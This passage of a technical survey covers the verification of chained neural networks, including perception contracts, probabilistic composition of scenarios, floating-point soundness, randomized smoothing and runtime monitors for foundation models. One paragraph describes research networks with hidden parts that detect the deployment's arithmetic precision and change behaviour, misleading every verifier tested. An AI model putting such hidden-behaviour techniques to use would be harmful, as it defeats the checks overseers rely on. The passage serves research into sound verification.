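A racing drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. DaRePC needed 23 refinements, and the final contract contained only 72.4 per cent of the samples. All 20 simulations inside the proved conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them failed. These results are consistent with the proof, but a contract that leaves out over a quarter of the samples is, by itself, fairly limited evidence about the drone.

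In a follow-up paper, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function, so that a contract can also show that the system converges to its target. They again use the contract to find the conditions in which a vision-based system works.

### When conditions change on the way

A perception contract permits a set of estimates without assigning them probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives each estimate a probability and allows the conditions to change during a journey. A scenario is one condition, such as bright light, that lasts for a fixed number of steps.

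For each condition, they count how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. Combining these frequencies with a finite model of the controller and the motion gives the probability of every possible step. They then summarise a scenario by a matrix A, which holds the probability of getting from each safe state to each other one, and a vector b, which holds the probability of failing on the way. If one scenario with summary (A₁, b₁) precedes another with summary (A₂, b₂), the summary of the pair is

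(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

since the system either fails in the earlier scenario or survives it and fails in the later one.

For TaxiNet, the difference between conditions is striking. The network estimates the heading category correctly on 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues computed the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight:

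| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling all the images into one condition gives a figure that is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, so they also prove a rule for any order. Let φ be a condition on how likely the system is to be in each state. Suppose that whenever φ holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of failure is at most ε and φ holds again at the end if the system survives. If this is true of every scenario, the probability of failure over k of them, in any order, is at most

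1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Their small example has two safe states, from which the system fails with probability 0.2 and 0.1. If φ requires that neither state has a probability above 0.7, the worst case is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, which is better than 0.2. (The paper gives 0.15 here, which its own numbers don't support.)

The bounds on the real examples are weak. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark conditions, ε is 0.306, so the bound after ten scenarios is about 97 per cent. For a model racing car that navigates by LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser beams), ε is 0.13 per track segment if the track has only straights and right turns, and 0.74 if it also has left turns. Watson and colleagues advise treating these probabilities with caution because the models are so coarse. The comparison between turns is probably more useful, since a designer can use it to identify which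 part of the system to improve.

Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for the aircraft and six minutes for the car, and combining them takes almost no time. PRISM, a standard tool for probabilistic models, took eight minutes to analyse 64 bright scenarios in one piece.

### Correcting an estimate on the road

A contract starts from the true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) start from the estimate instead, and their method learns to produce a set that contains the true state with high probability. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) also work from the estimate to the true state, to correct a car's perception as it drives.

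The correction first uses a separate Bayesian network, which takes the estimate and outputs a range of true states that could have produced it. The network's weights are random, so running it repeatedly gives different answers. The system then picks the riskiest of these states that is still inside the invariant, for example the one closest to the vehicle ahead, and gives the controller the reading that perfect perception would give in that state. The car stays safe assuming that the true state is always in the network's range and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

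Miao and colleagues trained the correcting network on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. They then tested a cruise control system that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, using every combination of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. Adding the correcting network made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 and kept it safe in those nine. In the 33, the journey took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception, so the car was not simply braking all the time.

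They attribute the 12 failures to true states that were missing from the proposed range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. But the results also differ a lot between controllers. In bad weather, the correction fixed all 15 cases with the simplest steering method, 12 with another and only six with the third, so the controller's tolerance for poor estimates probably matters too.

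### Is there a network on both sides?

In the systems so far, only the perception side is a network. TaxiNet feeds a fixed rule that chooses among three commands, and the lane-following vehicle and the farm robot have programmed controllers. The landing aircraft and the drone follow planned paths using conventional control, and the cruise control system uses textbook steering and speed control. Watson and colleagues also use conventional controllers. Nobody has yet used these methods on a chain where the part that acts is also a network.

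The logic also allows the controller to be a neural network. Checking correctness requires knowing which commands the controller can give for a set of estimates, and a verifier can compute this for a small network with a few inputs. Computing the weakest assumption would first require finding every command the network could give in each cell of the finite model.

When both perception and control are networks, researchers have tended to merge them. Li, Yang and colleagues mention an earlier landing study that models the camera's geometry as a network and joins it to a network controller. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise bounds the controller, the motion and a surrogate for perception together. Merging avoids the need to find a contract, but it requires a model of what the camera sees.

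### Splitting a journey into stages

A task can also be split by time. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues train several networks to drive a model racing car, each for a different kind of track segment. The five kinds are straights, 90-degree left turns, 90-degree right turns, 120-degree left turns and 120-degree right turns.

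The controllers run in turn, and each outputs a steering angle that goes to the wheels, not to the next controller. The car's physical state (its position, heading and speed) passes from one stage to the next, so the intermediate condition has to be about that state.

Each kind of segment has a starting region and a finishing region, and the proof needs two facts:

- From every state in the starting region, the car reaches the finishing region without touching a wall.
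- Every state in the finishing region is also in the starting region of the next segment, whichever kind comes next.

The car can then complete any track built from these segments, however long, because each segment delivers it safely to the next.

An algorithm finds the regions by simulation, keeping the smallest boxes consistent with the runs so far. If a run starts inside one box and ends outside the next, the algorithm enlarges the next box to include the end point. If the boxes cannot also exclude every start that led to a crash, it reports failure. The resulting starting region is tiny. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the car has to start between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall and point within about a quarter of a degree of the track's direction. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged this region slightly for the proof.

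The car has no direct measurement of which type of segment it is in, so further networks predict this from 21 LiDAR distances and select the controller. The prediction can be wrong because a distant sharp turn looks just like a straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore prove each segment safe for the predicting networks and all the controllers together. The segment type is a meaningful interface between the two groups of networks, but the proof does not split there.

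The verification succeeded for all five kinds of segment. It divided the starting region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, which took between 5.8 and 12.2 hours each on average, or about 36,500 hours of computing for the four turns. Analysing the networks took only about five per cent of that time. Much of the rest went on the LiDAR, because a beam that might hit either of two walls creates separate cases. The controller acts only ten times a second, so the car can be 25 centimetres into a new segment before it switches, and allowing for this greatly increased the computing time. Without that allowance, 20 pieces per turn were enough, at two to three hours each.

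The split also made training easier. None of the single networks that the team trained for a whole track completed a lap, even with four times as many neurons per layer as the separate controllers. But retraining one controller later can invalidate the proofs for the others, because the car may choose the wrong controller in any segment.

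## How far does the guarantee reach into the system that runs?

A proof about g∘f covers a mathematical function on a stated set of inputs. In the running system, the images come from a camera instead of a generator, and the processor rounds every number. If the proof relies on a contract for a perception network, the network may also violate it.

### Images the generator can't draw

The taxiing proof holds for every image the generator can draw, so it matters how close other images come to that set. Katz and colleagues measure this with what they call recall. Take a training image o, recorded at position and heading s. Its distance from the generator G is

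d(o) = the smallest value of ‖o − G(z, s)‖ over all allowed latent variables z,

where the double bars mean Euclidean distance. Finding it is another search over a network's inputs, so verification tools that can optimise can also compute d(o). The recall at a distance r is the share of training images with d(o) ≤ r. The definition allows some distance because a generator will almost never reproduce a photograph exactly.

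Katz and colleagues plot these distances but give no single recall figure. For scale, changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The error is usually spread across the whole image, and a distance of 1 shared equally among 128 pixels changes each by about 9 per cent of the brightness range. The generator used in the proof has smaller distances than the rejected one, which drew only the stretches between dashes. The worst match from the generator used in the proof only shifts the angle of the runway's edge line slightly, while the rejected generator's worst match is missing large parts of the centre-line dashes.

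Recall is useful for choosing between generators, but it doesn't extend the proof to real images, because the controller may respond differently to a photograph than to a generated image near it. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, its steering angle can differ by at most L × r between images a distance r apart, so one could widen every computed steering range by that much and rerun the proof. Katz and colleagues leave combining a generator with pixel noise to future work. They report that the camera network makes similar errors on real and generated images, and that simulated runs from nine starting positions look similar with either kind of image.

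The measure also uses the images the generator was trained on. A separate set of images would be a fairer test, but even perfect recall would give no information about images taken in rain or at another airport.

### Rounded numbers

Suppose a chain applies f(x) = x + 2^24 and then g(v) = v − 2^24, and the specification requires an output of at least 1 for every x between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic g(f(x)) = x, so the specification holds. But just above 2^24, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. For x = 1, f's output rounds to 2^24 and the deployed chain outputs 0, which violates the specification even though the proof is correct for real arithmetic. If a tool merged the networks and combined the two additions, the constants would cancel and the merged file would output 1, unlike the deployed chain.

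The example adapts a sum from Szász and colleagues. Ordinary networks don't contain constants like these, and rounding usually matters only when a specification barely holds. However, Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit the gap. They built networks with hidden parts that detect the precision or the order of operations in the deployment environment and change the network's behaviour. In exact arithmetic the hidden parts stay inactive, so a verifier analyses a harmless network. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

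The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run, so one input may have several possible outputs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it would still be analysing the real-valued network.

One remedy is to leave a margin. Suppose rounding moves f's output by at most δ_f and g's by at most δ_g, whatever the order of operations. If g has Lipschitz constant L_g, the running chain's output differs from the exact one by at most

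L_g × δ_f + δ_g.

A proof that the exact output meets the specification by this margin also covers the running chain. In the example, δ_f is at least 1, so the proof would correctly fail. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors are easier to bound. Researchers are also working on certificates for floating-point execution itself, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

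VNN-LIB 2.0 has a "real" type that lets a query leave out rounding, which most verifiers don't yet account for. Roy and colleagues included it to avoid excluding the many tools that reason over real numbers, and they present it as a step towards fully sound floating-point verification. Declaring float32 instead still leaves some ambiguity, because ONNX has no official formal semantics defining exactly what a network file computes. A working group began writing a formal semantics for part of ONNX in 2024, but it had no release date as of 2026.

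### A tested contract

Researchers can use program analysis to prove that a perception contract is correct. But they only test the network's conformance to the contract on data because, as Miao and colleagues explain, the network depends on its surroundings in complicated ways.

The aircraft-landing contract from the previous section contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. The proof covers a landing only if every estimate in it is inside the contract. If each estimate independently had a 92.4 per cent chance of being inside, only about 2 per cent of landings with 50 estimates would be covered. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions still succeeded, so the estimates outside the contract were probably either clustered or harmless. In either case, the simulations provide more of the evidence that this aircraft lands safely than the proof does.

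Miao and colleagues' cruise control has the same weakness, because the range of states that the correcting network proposes doesn't always contain the true state. They expect any other method that learns the range from data to have this problem too.

### Adding up the probabilities

If a contract can fail, one can still bound how often the chain fails. Let B be the intermediate condition. Suppose that f's output breaks B with probability at most p. Suppose also that, on the vectors f actually delivers, the probability that a vector meets B but g's output breaks G is at most q. Whenever the chain's output breaks G, one of these two things has happened, so

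probability that the chain fails ≤ p + q.

With p = 1 per cent and q = 2 per cent, the chain fails at most 3 per cent of the time, whether or not the networks' errors are independent. The true figure may be lower, because the chain can still give an acceptable output after f violates its contract.

If a sound verifier has proved that g meets G on all of B, then q is zero, apart from rounding, and only p remains to be estimated by testing. If f passes n independent tests without a failure, p is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so it takes about 3,000 passes to support a bound of 0.1 per cent. This bound applies to one run of the chain. Over a journey of 1,000 images, 0.1 per cent per image adds up to 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing about the journey as a whole.

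It's tempting to estimate q from g's own test set, for example by testing a controller on true positions. But q depends on the vectors that f delivers, which can be much harder for g. Suppose g fails on 0.1 per cent of clean vectors and on half of slightly distorted ones, and that f distorts 10 per cent of its outputs without ever breaking B. Then p is zero and the clean test suggests q = 0.1 per cent, but the chain fails about 5.1 per cent of the time:

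0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509.

Measuring q properly means running f and testing g on its outputs, so one might as well count the chain's failures directly, unless a proof covers g or the separate figures help find the fault. When a component changes, separate figures save work only if f stays the same, because the old p is then still valid, whereas replacing f means measuring both numbers again.

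### A denoiser and a classifier as one black box

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured this effect in a chain where a denoiser D removes noise from an image and a classifier f labels the result. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so its output is

original image + a constant × (true noise − estimated noise).

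Any error in the estimate therefore remains in the picture the classifier receives. On 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the denoised pictures differed more from the originals as the noise increased, by both pixel and visual similarity measures. So a classifier that does well on clean photographs may do worse in the chain.

The purpose of this chain is a method called randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier without analysing its inside. Add random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image x, run the chain, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If the most likely label has probability p_a and the runner-up has p_b, the smoothed label stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

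(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

This theorem holds for any classifier, so it also holds for f∘D. Its probabilities describe the whole chain, so there is no need to find a condition on the interface or work out how the two networks' errors combine. The denoiser is included because ordinary classifiers are inaccurate on noisy inputs, which would make p_a small. With a good denoiser in front, an existing classifier can be used unchanged.

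Hedayatnia and colleagues improve the chain by training the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. They start from random noise, adjust it step by step until the denoised image confuses the classifier as much as possible, and train the classifier on the result. They report the best certified accuracy to date on the image benchmarks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also experiments on ImageNet, with a large pretrained denoiser and a classifier that labels 88.6 per cent of ordinary validation images correctly. Its tests use 250 images and noise levels of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Taking five votes after the noise step instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper explains this by saying that voting strengthens the leading label, which helps on easy images, whereas extra denoising steps added randomness.

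This is the most practical guarantee so far for a chain of large networks, but it covers only small changes to one image and an output that is a label. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate can be wrong with some small chosen probability. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so the deployed system has to run the chain many times for each image, and a system that runs the same two networks once doesn't have it.

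### Probabilities inside the contracts

A fixed q is often too crude for a vehicle, because a controller's safety varies with the detector's accuracy. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that can handle this relationship when it is linear. Given a goal for the system and a contract for one component, the tool computes a contract for the missing component, an operation called the quotient. In a small example, the system's input i is at most 1, and its output must be at most 2i + 1. The first component outputs at most 2i. Pacti computes that the second component may assume an input o of at most 2 and must output at most o + 1.

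They apply this to a car that should stop at a crosswalk only if it detects a pedestrian. The distance to the crosswalk, d, is between 1 and 10, and t is the share of cases of each kind that the detector recognises.

| At the crosswalk | Required probability of safe behaviour | What the controller guarantees | Resulting requirement on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.99(1 − 0.1d) | 1.58t − 0.622, if t ≥ 0.6 | at least 1.02 − 0.063d and at least 0.6 |
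| Another object | 0.8(1 − 0.1d) | 0.068t + 0.93, if t ≥ 0.3 | at least 0.3 |
| Nothing | 0.95(1 − 0.1d) | 0.2t + 0.799, if t ≥ 0.6 | at least 0.6 |

At d = 1, the detector must recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians, and the car then behaves safely with probability 0.89. The required probability falls to about 0.5 at d = 5 and to zero at d = 10, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not a serious safety target. The method is useful because it gives the team building the detector a requirement they can test without knowing anything about the controller.

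Testing is also the weak point, because Incer and colleagues check the detector's contract on a test set, and the guarantee is only as good as that set. Their controller figures come from a model in which the detector's error rates determine the probability of each next step. A real detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, and a model with fixed error rates may not capture this.

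*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* accounts for the limited data in a test. The method divides the states into cells and counts how often perception gives each estimate in each cell. It then puts a confidence interval around each frequency, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of safety consistent with those intervals. The method thus guarantees, with confidence 1 − α in the data, that a journey is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

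(The printed algorithm adjusts the intervals for the number of possible estimates but apparently not for the number of cells. The overall confidence may therefore be lower than 1 − α.)

To reuse the result in a new environment, the method collects fresh data there and computes the probability that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals. If this probability is high, the old safety bound should still apply.

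The first experiment simulates an agent that walks to a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69 per cent for a distant start to 84 per cent for a nearby one. The experiment also tested whether the old model applied in new environments. In four unshifted environments, the agent succeeded in every run, and the method gave 65 to 78 per cent confidence that the model applied. In ten environments with a large bias in the estimates, the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence was zero each time. The experiment left out smaller shifts because it was unclear how to label them, although users would most need the method in those cases.

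The confidence of 65 to 78 per cent is also weaker than it looks, because it is the median over all cells. Half of the cells may have lower confidence, and the theorem applies only if the old intervals hold everywhere. The paper uses the median because cells with little data make the minimum too low to be useful, and it claims the theorem only for the most conservative version.

The second experiment uses a real chain of two networks. A vision network estimates a toy car's position from a noisy image, and a controller network uses the estimate to drive the car up a hill. The method guarantees success with probability 99.91 per cent from each of two starting states. Both starts are easy because the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near top speed. The method runs the controller only at the corners of each cell, so it could miss a different action that the network chooses between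 them. This controller is small enough for a verifier to check that. In the experiments, the model did cover every real journey the team compared with it.

### Chains that contain foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data for many tasks, such as a language model or a model that handles both images and text. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose limiting what such a model's output can do instead of trying to prove the model correct. They argue that proof is the wrong goal because the model is too large and its task too open-ended.

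In this design, the foundation model helps turn sensor data into a symbolic description of the scene's objects, positions and relations, which ordinary software can check. A contract at this interface specifies the conditions under which the model should work and the requirements its output must meet, including how it reports uncertainty. The model must also be able to output "unknown". The conversion needs its own check because a description can have the right format and still be false.

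While the system runs, a monitor checks the contract and other safety conditions. If they fail, it can block an action or hand control to a simple, verified controller that does something safe, such as braking or hovering. This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, changes the earlier sum. Let m be the probability that the model breaks its contract and the monitor misses it, and r the probability that the safe controller takes over and fails. Then

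probability of failure ≤ m + q + r.

The foundation model's own failure rate p no longer appears, so the model can break its contract fairly often as long as the monitor detects each violation in time. But a false description of a scene can be plausible, and a monitor can check only what it can observe. Zheng and colleagues also expect testing to set many of the monitor's thresholds, so m would be estimated rather than proved.

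The demonstrations they cite cover parts of this design. NeuroSymLand turns a drone's perception into probabilistic statements about a landing site and uses them to assess safety. RusTReach combines a learned navigation policy with runtime calculations of where the vehicle could go next. Other researchers have verified a neural emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. None of these is a proof for a whole chain that contains a foundation model, and Zheng and colleagues consider complete verification of realistic pipelines still out of reach.

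For chains of language-model agents, *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) offers a more modest calculation. Its example is Claude Code, a coding agent, followed by Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The uncertainties in their measured scores are 0.031 and 0.065. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.031² + 0.065²), or about 0.072. In the worst case, it is the sum, 0.096. The paper recommends using the worst case for safety-critical pipelines. Its simulations support this, since the true combined uncertainty lies between the two figures when the agents' errors tend to rise together. These figures describe how precisely the agents were measured, so they can't be used as p and q.
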